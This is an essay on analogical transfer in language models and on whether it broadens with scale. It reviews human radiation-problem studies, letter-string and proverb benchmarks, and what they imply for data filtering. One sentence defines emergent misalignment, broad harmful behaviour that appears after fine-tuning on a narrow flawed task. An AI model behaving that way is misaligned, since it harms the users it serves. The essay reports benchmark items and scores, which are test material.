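# Does Analogical Transfer Broaden with Model Scale? The Evidence and Its Implications for Safety Forecasts

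## What analogical transfer is and how its breadth can be measured

Analogical transfer is the use of relational structure learned in one domain to solve a problem or choose an action in another. Relational structure is the pattern of relations among the parts of a situation, regardless of what the parts are. For example, a general who splits his army among several roads and a doctor who splits a beam among several angles are using the same structure. Psychologists have studied analogical transfer in people for more than four decades. More recently, researchers have given similar problems to large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it.

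Language models have grown enormously in scale, meaning the number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train them. It is an open question whether their transfer also broadens as they grow. A larger model could get better at every problem that resembles its training data but improve little on problems that are very different.

The answer matters for two kinds of safety measure. A data-based safety measure controls what a model trains on, mainly by removing dangerous material, as in pretraining data filtering. A narrow-training safety measure trains a model on a limited set of cases, such as refusals of harmful requests. Developers hope that what the model learns will either extend to other cases or stay limited to the training cases.

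### Analogy as a match of relations

The best-known account of analogy is structure-mapping theory. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) argues that a good analogy depends on shared relations rather than the number of features two things have in common. People do not think "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is a better analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Only the relation "twice as great" matters, and it holds in every pair.

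Gentner's theory treats a domain as a set of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute concerns one object (the sun is yellow). A relation joins two or more objects (the planet revolves around the sun), and a higher-order relation joins other relations (the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it). Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system first matches the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet. They then carry over the relations but not the attributes, so they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow, but $R(\text{planet}, \text{sun})$ becomes $R(\text{electron}, \text{nucleus})$, where $R$ is "revolves around".

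Some relations don't transfer either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, yet people carry over the difference in mass but not the difference in temperature. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, under which a relation is more likely to transfer if it belongs to a system of relations that constrain one another. Mass, distance, attraction and revolution form such a system, and temperature is not part of it. If the planet were the more massive body, for example, the sun would revolve around it.

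In Gentner's terms, a comparison is a literal similarity if the two things share both attributes and relations, as when another star system resembles ours. It is a mere appearance match if they share only attributes, as when a sunflower looks like the sun. She treats the line between literal similarity and analogy as a continuum. It therefore makes sense to speak of distance, because a researcher can hold the relations fixed and remove the shared attributes a few at a time. Transfer is near when the new case looks like the source and far when it does not. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), a review, notes that people generally find near analogies easier.

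### The radiation problem

Most of what psychologists know about far transfer in people comes from one puzzle, devised by Karl Duncker and published in English in 1945. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither the tissue nor the tumour. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour and together are strong enough to destroy it.

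Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a story with the same structure before they saw the puzzle. A general wants to take a fortress, but mines on the roads will go off under any large force, so he divides his army into small groups that converge on the fortress along different roads. In one experiment, participants could reread the story and knew that it might help, and 76% of them found the converging-rays solution or part of it, compared with 8% of people who had read no story. Another group read a story with the same solution but a different problem, in which a general spreads his troops over the same roads to put on an impressive parade. In that group the rate fell to 49%.

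In a later experiment, people memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they were told was a recall test, then tried to solve the radiation problem. Some got a one-sentence hint that one of the stories might be useful. Eleven of the 12 people with the hint solved the problem (92%), compared with 3 of the 15 without it (20%). Two of those three gave only partial solutions and reported that they had not thought of using the stories. The groups were small, but the gap is very large, and memory cannot explain it because both groups recalled the fortress story about equally well. The people without a hint had the knowledge they needed but failed to notice that it applied. When Gick and Holyoak dropped the two irrelevant stories, 43% solved the problem before getting a hint, and 76% had solved it once the hint was given.

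*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) tested how much of this failure comes from surface distance by varying surface and structure separately, which few experiments do. Its source story was about a broken filament inside a sealed lightbulb. In one version the repairers use lasers, which resemble X-rays; in another they use ultrasound, which resembles them less. Before any hint, 69% of the laser readers and 38% of the ultrasound readers solved the radiation problem. Including those who solved it after the hint, the totals were 75% and 81%, a difference of one person in groups of 16. Changing the structure lowered success even after the hint. In some versions the glass was no longer at risk, and the only difficulty was that no single machine was strong enough. Averaged over lasers and ultrasound, this change cut the success rate from 54% to 23% before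 the hint and from 78% to 54% in total.

So surface distance mainly kept people from finding the right source, while a structural mismatch also kept them from using it. Holyoak and Koh changed only one surface feature, and they cautioned that changing several at once might also make the mapping harder.

They also distinguished surface from structure differently from Gentner. They counted a feature as structural if it makes a causal difference to reaching the goal, whatever its grammatical form. Anyone building a test on this definition has to know what the solution depends on, whereas Gentner's distinction depends only on how a description is put together.

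### What comparing two stories adds

People are better at analogical transfer when they form a schema, an abstract pattern drawn from several cases that they can apply to new ones. For the radiation problem, the schema is roughly "when one large force would do damage on the way, send many small ones from different sides". Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, first tried to get people to form it from a single story. They asked for summaries, stated the principle outright and supplied a diagram, all with little success. Two stories worked better. People who described how the stories were alike often formed the schema as they did so, and the quality of their schema strongly predicted transfer. Stating the principle or supplying a diagram also helped when people had two stories.

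Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether a second story helps even when people aren't asked to compare the two. They gave two stories to everyone in the relevant groups but asked only some of them for a comparison. Before the hint, 47% of those who compared the stories solved the radiation problem, against 16% of those who did not. After the hint, the totals rose to 68% and 74%, so comparing seems to have helped people notice the analogy more than apply it.

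The advantage disappeared in the next experiment, when half an hour of unrelated questionnaires separated the stories from the problem. Solution rates before a hint fell to 11% and 10%, about the same as with no story. Catrambone and Holyoak did get unprompted transfer after a week's delay, but they had to use three stories, ask pointed questions about them and reword the problem. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison the best-established way of promoting relational transfer, which is fair, although its effect depended on considerable support in these experiments.

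A language model's training data may contain thousands of instances of a common relation, whereas a student may have only two stories to compare. That is a reason to suspect that training could produce schemas that apply widely, though nobody points out which instances to compare.

### Three meanings of transfer in a language model

Cognitive scientists distinguish retrieval, finding a relevant source in memory, from mapping, matching the source's parts to those of the new case. Petersen and colleagues point out that a model's counterpart to memory is mostly its training data. Claims about "transfer" in models mix up at least three things that differ in how much retrieval they require.

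In-prompt transfer means applying a relation shown in the prompt. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested GPT-3, a long-outdated OpenAI model, on grids of digits with the last cell missing. In a typical grid, the digits rise by two from cell to cell along each row. GPT-3 scored above the average of 40 undergraduates. The prompt contained everything needed to infer the rule, so the task resembles the radiation problem when the solver already has both the story and the hint.

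In transfer from training, a model applies a relation that it learned in training and that the prompt does not mention. The model's position is closer to that of the people who had memorised the fortress story and had no hint. This kind of transfer overlaps with out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from facts that it learned in training and that are absent from the prompt. Transfer from training is the main concern for anyone who filters dangerous material out of a training set, because the model could fill the gap with structure learned in neighbouring fields.

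Behavioural transfer is a change of conduct in one domain after training in another. It usually comes up in discussions of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. One much-studied case is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. Such a change need not involve analogy, because fine-tuning might shift a general tendency, such as readiness to comply, that affects behaviour in every domain. The case for analogy is stronger if behaviour changes more in domains that share the training task's relational structure than in equally distant domains that do not.

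Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. People's success rate fell from 92% to 20% when Gick and Holyoak removed one sentence, and a benchmark that includes the source in the prompt could overstate unprompted transfer by as much.

### Transfer radius, absolute and relative

The breadth of transfer can be measured by the transfer radius, the greatest surface distance at which transfer still exceeds a stated threshold. Let $T(d)$ be a model's success rate at surface distance $d$ from the source, with the relational structure held constant. The absolute radius is the largest $d$ for which $T(d)$ exceeds a fixed level, such as 40%. The relative radius is the largest $d$ for which $T(d)$ exceeds a fixed share of the near score, $T(\text{near})$, such as 40% of it.

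The two can disagree. The figures below are invented to show how.

| Invented model | Near | Middle | Far | Share of near score kept (middle, far) | Absolute radius (above 40%) | Relative radius (above 40% of near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 30% | 15% | 50%, 25% | Near | Middle |
| Large A | 90% | 45% | 22.5% | 50%, 25% | Middle | Middle |
| Large B | 90% | 80% | 60% | 89%, 67% | Far | Far |

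Large A has a wider absolute radius than the small model because its 45% score meets the threshold and the small model's 30% does not. But Large A scores exactly 1.5 times as much at every distance, so it keeps the same share of its near score as the small model does. Large B has a wider absolute radius and also keeps a larger share of its near score.

The absolute form matters most for safety. If a developer has withheld material on a dangerous subject, the concern is whether the model can still perform the dangerous task well enough to help someone. Large A may have reached that level at middle distance, and the proportional rise in its near score does not reduce the risk. The relative form is useful for studying mechanism. A model that keeps more of its near score at a distance may represent relations in a way that depends less on words and topics, whereas a constant share is consistent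 with a model that is simply better at the task.

Even the relative form depends on the measure used. In odds (successes per failure), the small model's near score is 3.5 times its middle score, compared with 11 times for Large A and 2.25 times for Large B. By this measure, Large A falls off more steeply than the small model, and Large B still falls off least. A claim that transfer has broadened is better supported when it holds under different measures.

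In the human experiments, some people solve the problem without a source, so studies need a baseline from models or people who haven't seen it. Holyoak and Koh put typical success rates for the radiation problem at about 10% with no story, 30% with a story and no hint, and 75% with a hint, and they credited only the 20 points between the first two figures to spontaneous use of the analogy. The small model's 15% at far distance might be mostly success that didn't depend on the source. The radius depends on whether the test includes retrieval. With a 40% threshold, the radius for readers of the lightbulb stories includes ultrasound after the hint (81%) but not before it (38%).

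Surface distance has no natural unit either. Researchers can measure it by overlap in wording, difference of topic or human ratings, so two studies that both report "far" transfer may have tested quite different distances.

### What can pass for a wider radius

The most obvious source of error is a test whose answers the model has memorised. In another experiment, Holyoak and Koh recruited students whose psychology textbook explained the radiation problem, and 81% of them solved the lightbulb problem, against 10% of students with other textbooks. A modern model's training data almost certainly include the radiation problem with its answer, so a correct solution may involve no transfer at all. Larger models also tend to memorise more, which would look just like a radius that widens with scale. Webb and colleagues wrote their digit grids from scratch to avoid this. Another remedy is the counterfactual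 task, which changes one convention of a familiar task, such as the order of the alphabet, so that memorised answers fail.

Ceiling effects distort the relative radius in particular. Suppose one model scores 98% near and 60% far, and its successor scores 99% and 80%. The share kept rises from 61% to 81%, but the near score had almost no room to improve. On harder near problems, the successor might have gained just as much. Very low scores cause a similar problem. Catrambone and Holyoak declined to draw any conclusion about whether comparison had helped, because both of their groups scored near 10% after the delay.

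Other things can change along with a model's size. The GPT-3 variants that Webb and colleagues tested shared a base model but differed in their later fine-tuning. The newest did particularly well, which the team attributed to several factors. If models can differ in this way without growing, a comparison between a company's small old model and its large new one is weak evidence about the effect of scale alone. It is much better to compare models of different sizes trained on the same data by the same method.

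Reasoning effort, the amount of working a model produces before it answers, has to be considered separately because developers and users can raise it without further training. A model that works at length can try many possible sources in turn, which is close to being given the hint. Its radius may then widen even though training has added nothing new. Studies of scale therefore have to hold effort constant or report results at several levels. The high-effort result is the relevant one for a safety estimate, since a person intending misuse would choose that setting.

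## Letter-string analogies in familiar and invented alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver changes one row of letters in the same way that another row has changed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a small domain for studying analogy. They suit the study of transfer distance because they require almost no outside knowledge and a researcher can keep the rule while changing the alphabet. The prompt supplies an example of the change and, for an invented alphabet, the order of the letters, so the puzzles test only in-prompt transfer.

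### One problem in two alphabets

If a b c d changes to a b c e in the ordinary alphabet, most people say that i j k l should change to i j k m. They notice that the last letter changed to the next one in the alphabet, and do the same to the l.

Now take a scrambled alphabet, set out here in three rows:

| Positions | Letters in order |
|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | x y l k w b f z t n j r |
| 13 to 20 | q a h v g m u o |
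| 21 to 26 | p d i c s e |

Here b f z t changes to b f z n, and the task is to change p d i c in the same way. In this alphabet n comes right after t, so the last letter has again been replaced by its successor. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Written as positions in the alphabet, 6 7 8 9 becomes 6 7 8 10, so 21 22 23 24 becomes 21 22 23 25.

A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet will be puzzled by the step from t to n and may answer p d i d. Another might take the rule to be "make the last letter n" and answer p d i n. The puzzle allows that reading, but researchers mark the more abstract answer as correct because people generally prefer it.

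The same alphabet allows a harder version in which the change skips a letter. If q a h v becomes q a h m, the last letter has moved two places, skipping g, so k w b f should become k w b t. Researchers call the size of the step the interval, which is 2 here.

### GPT-3 and the first objections

Webb and colleagues gave ordinary-alphabet problems to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. The problems used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, moving the last letter forward in the alphabet, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, replacing an out-of-place letter, and sorting. In the harder problems, the second row also differed from the example in up to three ways, such as running backwards or having every letter doubled.

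GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. Problems that were harder for the students tended to be harder for GPT-3 too (a correlation of 0.7 across problem types). Each added difference cut GPT-3's odds by about half and the students' by about a third. GPT-3 also did well when words replaced the letters. For example, if "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "cold cool warm" becomes "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues took this success as a sign that the model had an abstract notion of succession that it could apply across domains.

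De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, repeated the experiment with the open-weights model Mixtral-8x7B. They confirmed the original effects on digit matrices and story analogies, but Mixtral did not show the original model's advantage over people on letter strings.

Critics raised the more basic objection that a model might complete "i j k" from familiarity with the ordinary alphabet, which appears all over the web. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), argued that the original methods could not establish zero-shot reasoning, the ability to solve a new kind of problem without training on it or worked examples. When they scrambled the alphabet and widened the interval between letters, GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one of the six kinds of change.

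Lewis and Mitchell (2025) ran the most systematic version of this test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places, also made up alphabets of non-letter symbols, and compared 263 people recruited online with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models scored lower as the alphabet became less familiar and lowest with symbols.

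That contrast faded on harder problems. With three added differences, people scored 26% and the models scored between 8% and 20%. The choice of alphabet made little difference to either group's scores, though scores that low had little room to fall.

GPT-3 also beat both of its successors on the simplest problems, so at that stage, at least, newer models did not necessarily transfer more broadly. Lewis and Mitchell saw a slight version of this pattern in the ordinary alphabet too, and suggested that it might be due to the later models' fine-tuning, which went beyond completing text.

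They also retested the digit matrices, the grids of digits with a missing cell. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed GPT-4's score (81% to 79%), although the symbol set left out problems with rising or falling digits, on which GPT-3 had done especially badly. Moving the blank away from the bottom-right corner cut GPT-4's score to 48%, while people scored 72% on the originals and 77% with the blank moved. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine cases, so it had not misread the layout. One surface change can therefore have little effect on a model's score while another lowers it sharply, even if the second hardly affects people. A single ranking from "near" to "far" will not capture this.

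On 18 story analogies, GPT-4 chose the right story every time when it came first and 72% of the time when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. When the right story was reworded, GPT-4's score fell by 14 points and people's by 8, but 18 stories are too few to conclude much from that difference.

### The dispute over counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that problems in a scrambled alphabet test counting as well as analogy. To see that t has moved one place to n, a solver has to locate both letters in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that period were known to be bad at counting along lists. GPT-4 might have understood the analogy but failed to work out the positions.

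They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. On the fully scrambled alphabet shown above, GPT-4 alone scored 21.7%, but with code it did about as well as people. The same system scored 22.5% when they told it not to run code, so the code accounted for the gain. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting) helped somewhat but left it well below people. They also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were, for gaps of up to two places in either direction, and it was right only 10.8% of the time.

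The model decided when to use code, and used it only to look up positions. Webb and colleagues listed its errors by problem type in the first version of their reply, a 2024 preprint. Subtracting those errors gives 40 of 60 problems solved at interval 1 and 30 of 60 at interval 2. At interval 2, the model failed nine of the ten problems about extending a sequence. In those nine, it wrongly assumed that the step in the example was one place instead of using code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the step and got the answer right. Results were nearly the same in a second scrambled alphabet that the team had not published before, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation.

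Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, arguing that solving the problem requires only understanding what "next" means in the given alphabet, not knowing that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 seemed to have that understanding. It was always right when they asked for the letter after a given one, and at least 97% accurate when they asked for the letter before. They added that Hofstadter had designed the domain to avoid arithmetic, so converting letters to numbers misses its purpose.

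These findings conflict less than they seem to. Naming the letter that follows t is a different task from seeing t and n and noticing that one follows the other. GPT-4 was failing at the second task, which a solver has to do before it can apply the rule to a new row. The teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets, so their figures are not strictly comparable. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as analogy. If analogy means matching relations that the solver already has, then finding them is a preliminary step and the counting defence works. If finding the relations is a large part of analogy, as Hofstadter's tradition holds, then GPT-4 failed at analogy.

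The experiment with code shows that once GPT-4 had the positions, it could usually infer a rule and apply it. However, the code also turned a strange problem into a familiar one about whole numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this but reply that people also recast puzzles to solve them, and that GPT-4 chose the conversion unprompted. Both points are fair, but measuring a transfer radius still requires separate results for the model with code and the model without it, because the model with code can convert a far problem into a near one.

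### Failures that counting does not explain

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, found more evidence of trouble with numbers in a task with a larger surface distance. They paired words with rows of symbols and asked students and models to complete the last pair. In one problem, horse and cat each go with four asterisks, ant and bee each go with six exclamation marks, chicken goes with two exclamation marks, and the symbols for "human" are missing. The number of symbols is the number of legs and an asterisk indicates a mammal, so the answer is two asterisks.

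GPT-4 gave the expected answer about 70% of the time when the rule depended on categories, such as whether an animal was a mammal, but 20% to 30% of the time when the rule depended on a quantity, such as the number of legs. This supports the counting defence for GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model of similar general ability, did not differ significantly from the students in any of the four conditions, so not all leading models of the time had this weakness.

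Models also failed for reasons unrelated to counting. In a second set of problems, square might go with C C C, rectangle with c c c and circle with C C, so that oval should go with c c. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 405B (an open-weights model from Meta with 405 billion parameters) did about as well as students. When Musker and colleagues changed the order of the example lines, all three models got worse, while the students did not. When they replaced the words with unrelated ones, the problems could still be solved by ignoring the words and continuing the pattern of symbols, but the students' scores fell by about 15 percentage points and Claude 3's by about 50.

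Musker and colleagues conclude that language models offer a "how-possibly" explanation of human analogy, because general learning from text can produce the ability without built-in machinery for it. The models are unlikely to offer a "how-actually" explanation, an account of how people do it, because people and models make errors under different conditions. This distinction matters little for forecasting what models will be able to do, but it matters more for predicting where they will fail, since what people find hard about an analogy may be a poor guide.

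Their results also bear on scale. Pythia, with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the basic problems, and Falcon, with 40 billion, solved about 10%, while Llama 405B scored close to the students. But Llama had extensive post-training (the fine-tuning that follows the main training run), and the two smaller models had not been trained on human feedback. Musker and colleagues think that parameters and data explain a significant but unknown share of the improvement, and this comparison can't support much more than that.

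### Children, adults and models on three alphabets

A scrambled alphabet tests only one distance from the familiar one. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared three alphabets at different distances: Latin letters, Greek letters and an arbitrary list of keyboard symbols. They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, with about 55 runs of each model. Each alphabet had five problems with the same structure, using rules simple enough for the children, such as "a b changes to a c, so what does g h change to?" The last column below is calculated from the paper's scores.

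| | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Share of Latin score kept on symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | 101% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | 108% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | 23% |

Children and adults did as well with symbols as with letters, while every model did worse at each step from Latin to Greek to symbols. With a threshold of 40%, the absolute transfer radius extends to symbols for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to Greek for Llama, and only to Latin for Gemma. The University of Amsterdam's press release *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) reported 67% for children and 34% for AI. The 34% figure matches the average of the four models' symbol scores, which range from 14% to 48%.

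Stevenson and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately to find the cause. All four models could apply a rule about repeating symbols, which does not depend on the symbols' order, but they had trouble with rules that do, such as "move back one" or "move forward two". Claude 3.5 could name the neighbours of a given letter or symbol about equally well in all three alphabets, but its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%, so knowing the order was not enough. Unlike children and adults, the models also sometimes copied a change literally, writing g c where the rule called for g i. Stevenson and colleagues concluded that the models could not treat an unfamiliar list as an alphabet as flexibly as people do, and agreed with earlier researchers who regard robust analogical transfer as uniquely human.

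That conclusion was too strong for the evidence even at the time. The experiment limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room for intermediate steps. That is a reasonable way to test immediate responses, but it gives little evidence of what a model can do when it can work through a problem. The comparison with people was also inexact, because the models were given the Greek letters as names ("alpha", "beta") and an extra worked example.

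The most useful evidence on scale is a brief comparison of model sizes. Stevenson and colleagues also tested smaller and older models from the same four developers, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Larger models improved on smaller ones, especially on symbols, as we would expect if analogical transfer broadened with scale. Comparing three sizes of one Llama generation also isolates the effect of size much better than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4o. However, each family includes only a few models, and the best Latin scores had less room to rise than the symbol scores.

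No retest of these problems with current models appears to have been published. Small models can still struggle even with the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a test of two small open models, with worked examples in the prompt and no room for reasoning. Both largely solved the "move forward one" rule after two examples. On "move back one", a Gemma model was right 23.6% of the time on the letter that should change, and every time on a letter that should stay the same.

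### Current models on the scrambled alphabet

The best evidence on large recent models comes from Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. They gave five models from different companies the scrambled-alphabet test that Webb and colleagues had used with GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran at three levels of reasoning effort, and the others ran at their providers' default settings. Each configuration received 1,200 problems, 100 for each of the six kinds of change at each interval.

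| Model | Interval 1 | Interval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.17% | 97.33% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that an earlier sample of people scored at interval 2, and GPT-5.4 came close to a perfect score. GPT-4 had scored 21.7% across both intervals. On this test, the best models now outperform people, reversing the gap that critics found in 2023 and 2024.

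The human figure is a weak baseline. It comes from 97 people whom Webb and colleagues recruited online and paid $3 each for six problems. Lewis and Mitchell's participants averaged 75% on the same six kinds of change at interval 1, though their alphabets were mostly less scrambled. Qwen and GLM still score below that average at interval 1. GPT-5.4 scores well above both human baselines.

Scores also varied widely between kinds of problem. At interval 2, Qwen scored 3% at replacing an out-of-place letter and GLM scored 7%. Without that task, Qwen's average at interval 2 would be about 75%. Ambiguity may account for some of these failures. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 of its problems of this kind, but Webb and colleagues judged that 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Sorting problems can also be ambiguous. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the rule could be "sort the letters"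 or "swap the second and fourth", and the two give different answers for the next row. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer. But GPT-5.4 scored at least 93% on every kind of change, so a strong enough model can find the intended rule.

### What closed the gap

GPT-5.4 makes fewer than one error in 50 problems, even in an alphabet that breaks every familiar sequence. This rules out the explanation that GPT-4 failed because language models can only reproduce familiar sequences. Long and colleagues do not mention giving the models a code tool, so the best ones can probably now track positions without one. This fits the claim by Webb and colleagues that an auxiliary weakness was holding GPT-4 back, but it would also fit a general improvement in finding relations.

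Memorisation is another possible explanation. Hodel and West put their problems online in 2023, and Webb and colleagues later posted their own set, using the same alphabet. Any of the five models may have been trained on these problems. Webb and colleagues checked for this in GPT-4 by using a new alphabet, but Long and colleagues did not repeat the check. Memorisation seems unlikely to explain most of the result, since the same public material did not help GLM-5.3 much, but testing the models on a second alphabet would be an easy way to find out.

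It is much harder to say what part scale played. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI changed the model, its training data, its post-training and the amount of reasoning it does before answering. Webb and colleagues had told GPT-4 to give only the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 89.33% at interval 1 on low reasoning effort and 99.17% on high, so raising the effort cut the error rate from about one in nine to one in 120 with no further training. Long and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, the setting needed for a fair comparison with the original GPT-4 result.

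Parameter count alone cannot explain the progress. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3.8-27B both have about 27 billion parameters, but Gemma, the older model, scored 14% on symbols in 2024, while Qwen scored more than 60% on the scrambled alphabet. The size of the gap means little because the tests differed, as did how much working each model could do before answering. Still, the gap suggests that better data, post-training and reasoning can help a model solve analogies in unfamiliar alphabets without making it larger, and forecasts based on parameter counts would miss this.

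The surface distance in this test is also short, because the letters are familiar, the layout is the same, and the prompt states the new order in full. Interval 2 makes the relation harder to spot but does not move the problem further from the familiar alphabet, so GLM's drop from 58.67% to 29.50% reflects difficulty more than distance. Long and colleagues did not include the ordinary alphabet, so their scores have no near condition to compare with and cannot be used to measure the relative radius. The scores do show that the absolute radius of the best models now covers a scrambled alphabet at almost any threshold.

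## Analogies between stories, proverbs and visual patterns

Two stories or proverbs can differ on the surface much more than two letter strings can. "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade" share no topic, yet both describe a provider with nothing left to give. In a letter-string problem, the prompt can state the order of a scrambled alphabet, but with stories and proverbs the solver has to infer the relation from the meaning of the words. These tests are therefore closer to the analogies people use in practice, but a model can fail them because it misunderstands the text, even if it could handle the relation.

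### Matching proverbs to situations

Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026), in *ADAGE*, tested 14 open-weights models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, on matching proverbs to everyday situations in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. In one Japanese item, a mathematics teacher checks exam papers twice with a scanner and proofreads them for typos before handing them out. The model has to choose the proverb that fits best:

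| Proverb | Role in the test |
|---|---|
| Tap the stone bridge before crossing | Correct answer |
| Experience is worth more than a tortoise's shell | Most similar proverb from another theme |
| An inch ahead is darkness | Proverb from the same theme, boldness and caution |
| Ten people, ten colors | Unrelated proverb |

Four of the seven models that got this item wrong chose the tortoise. The situations had been written by a language model that had been told not to reuse any noun, verb or adjective from the proverb, and an automatic filter removed situations that were still too close to the proverb.

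Two of the model families came in five sizes each. The English scores below are from ePiC, an older proverb test with five options instead of four, so random guessing scores 20% in English and 25% in the other languages.

| Model | English | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 18.4% | 24.5% | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.0% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.4% | 50.6% | 30.3% | 55.0% |
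| Gemma 3 12B | 81.3% | 65.3% | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 41.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 57.4% | 44.7% | 29.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77.8% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 79.8% | 65.5% | 28.9% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82.5% | 66.4% | 32.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 82.0% | 67.4% | 30.7% | 89.0% |

On Arabic, Gemma 3 rises from chance at the smallest size to 70.1% at 27 billion parameters. Qwen 3 gains 20.8 points between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but only 1.9 more by 32 billion. Its English score also levels off, rising 2.2 points from 8 to 32 billion, so the plateau is not specific to Arabic. Increasing model size further might add little, or the remaining items might be ambiguous. A human score on the Arabic items would help distinguish these explanations, but Haj Ahmed and Grissom cite only a human score for the English test. That score is 70%, from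 unscreened online workers, and the best models beat it.

The pattern of errors also changed with model size. The smallest Gemma spread its errors evenly over the three kinds of wrong proverb. The largest rarely chose the unrelated one, and its error rate was 16.2 points higher on the most similar proverb from another theme. As models grow, they make fewer errors, but surface similarity accounts for a larger share of them.

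### Language competence and relational ability

Most models stayed near chance on Amharic whatever their size. Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that poor understanding of Amharic limited the models, and the errors support this. A model that understood the text but missed the relation should tend to avoid the unrelated proverb, as models did in Arabic. In Amharic, each kind of wrong answer made up about a third of the errors. Even some of the largest models strongly favoured certain answer letters, and different models got almost none of the same items right.

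The same problem is easier to overlook in the languages in which models did well. After a correction for guessing, Gemma 3's Arabic score is 64% of its English score at 4 billion parameters and 76% at 27 billion. Larger models also know more Arabic, which could explain the rise without any widening of the relative radius, and there is no reason to think that the Arabic items require a more distant analogy between proverb and situation. Better training data can also raise Arabic scores with no increase in model size. Aya Expanse 8B, which had targeted multilingual training, beat its predecessor of the same size by 9.1 points on Arabic.

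A model may also have read many explanations of a familiar proverb, such as "look before you leap", and remember its meaning. It then only has to match the situation to a moral it already knows. This still uses a schema learned in training, but it requires less than working out what an unfamiliar proverb means. To test these abilities separately, researchers could supply each proverb's meaning in the prompt and ask plain comprehension questions about the situations.

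### Near and far stories

Earlier work shows why progress on near analogies is weak evidence of progress on far ones. In *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models*, Czinczoll, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2022) built SCAN, a set of 449 word analogies between unlike domains, such as argument and war. In that pairing, a debater corresponds to a combatant and a topic to a battleground. They compared SCAN with an established set of near analogies, such as France is to Paris as Germany is to Berlin.

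The score gives a model 1 point if the right word is its top guess, half a point if it is the second guess, and so on. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 0.057 on SCAN, and the smaller BERT averaged 0.044. Fine-tuning BERT on the near analogies raised its score on new near ones from 0.207 to 0.592 but lowered its SCAN score to 0.019. GPT-2 showed the same pattern. The SCAN scores were already so low that the drop may be weak evidence about relational ability, and both models are tiny by current standards. Still, the near scores alone would have wrongly suggested that fine-tuning also helped on SCAN.

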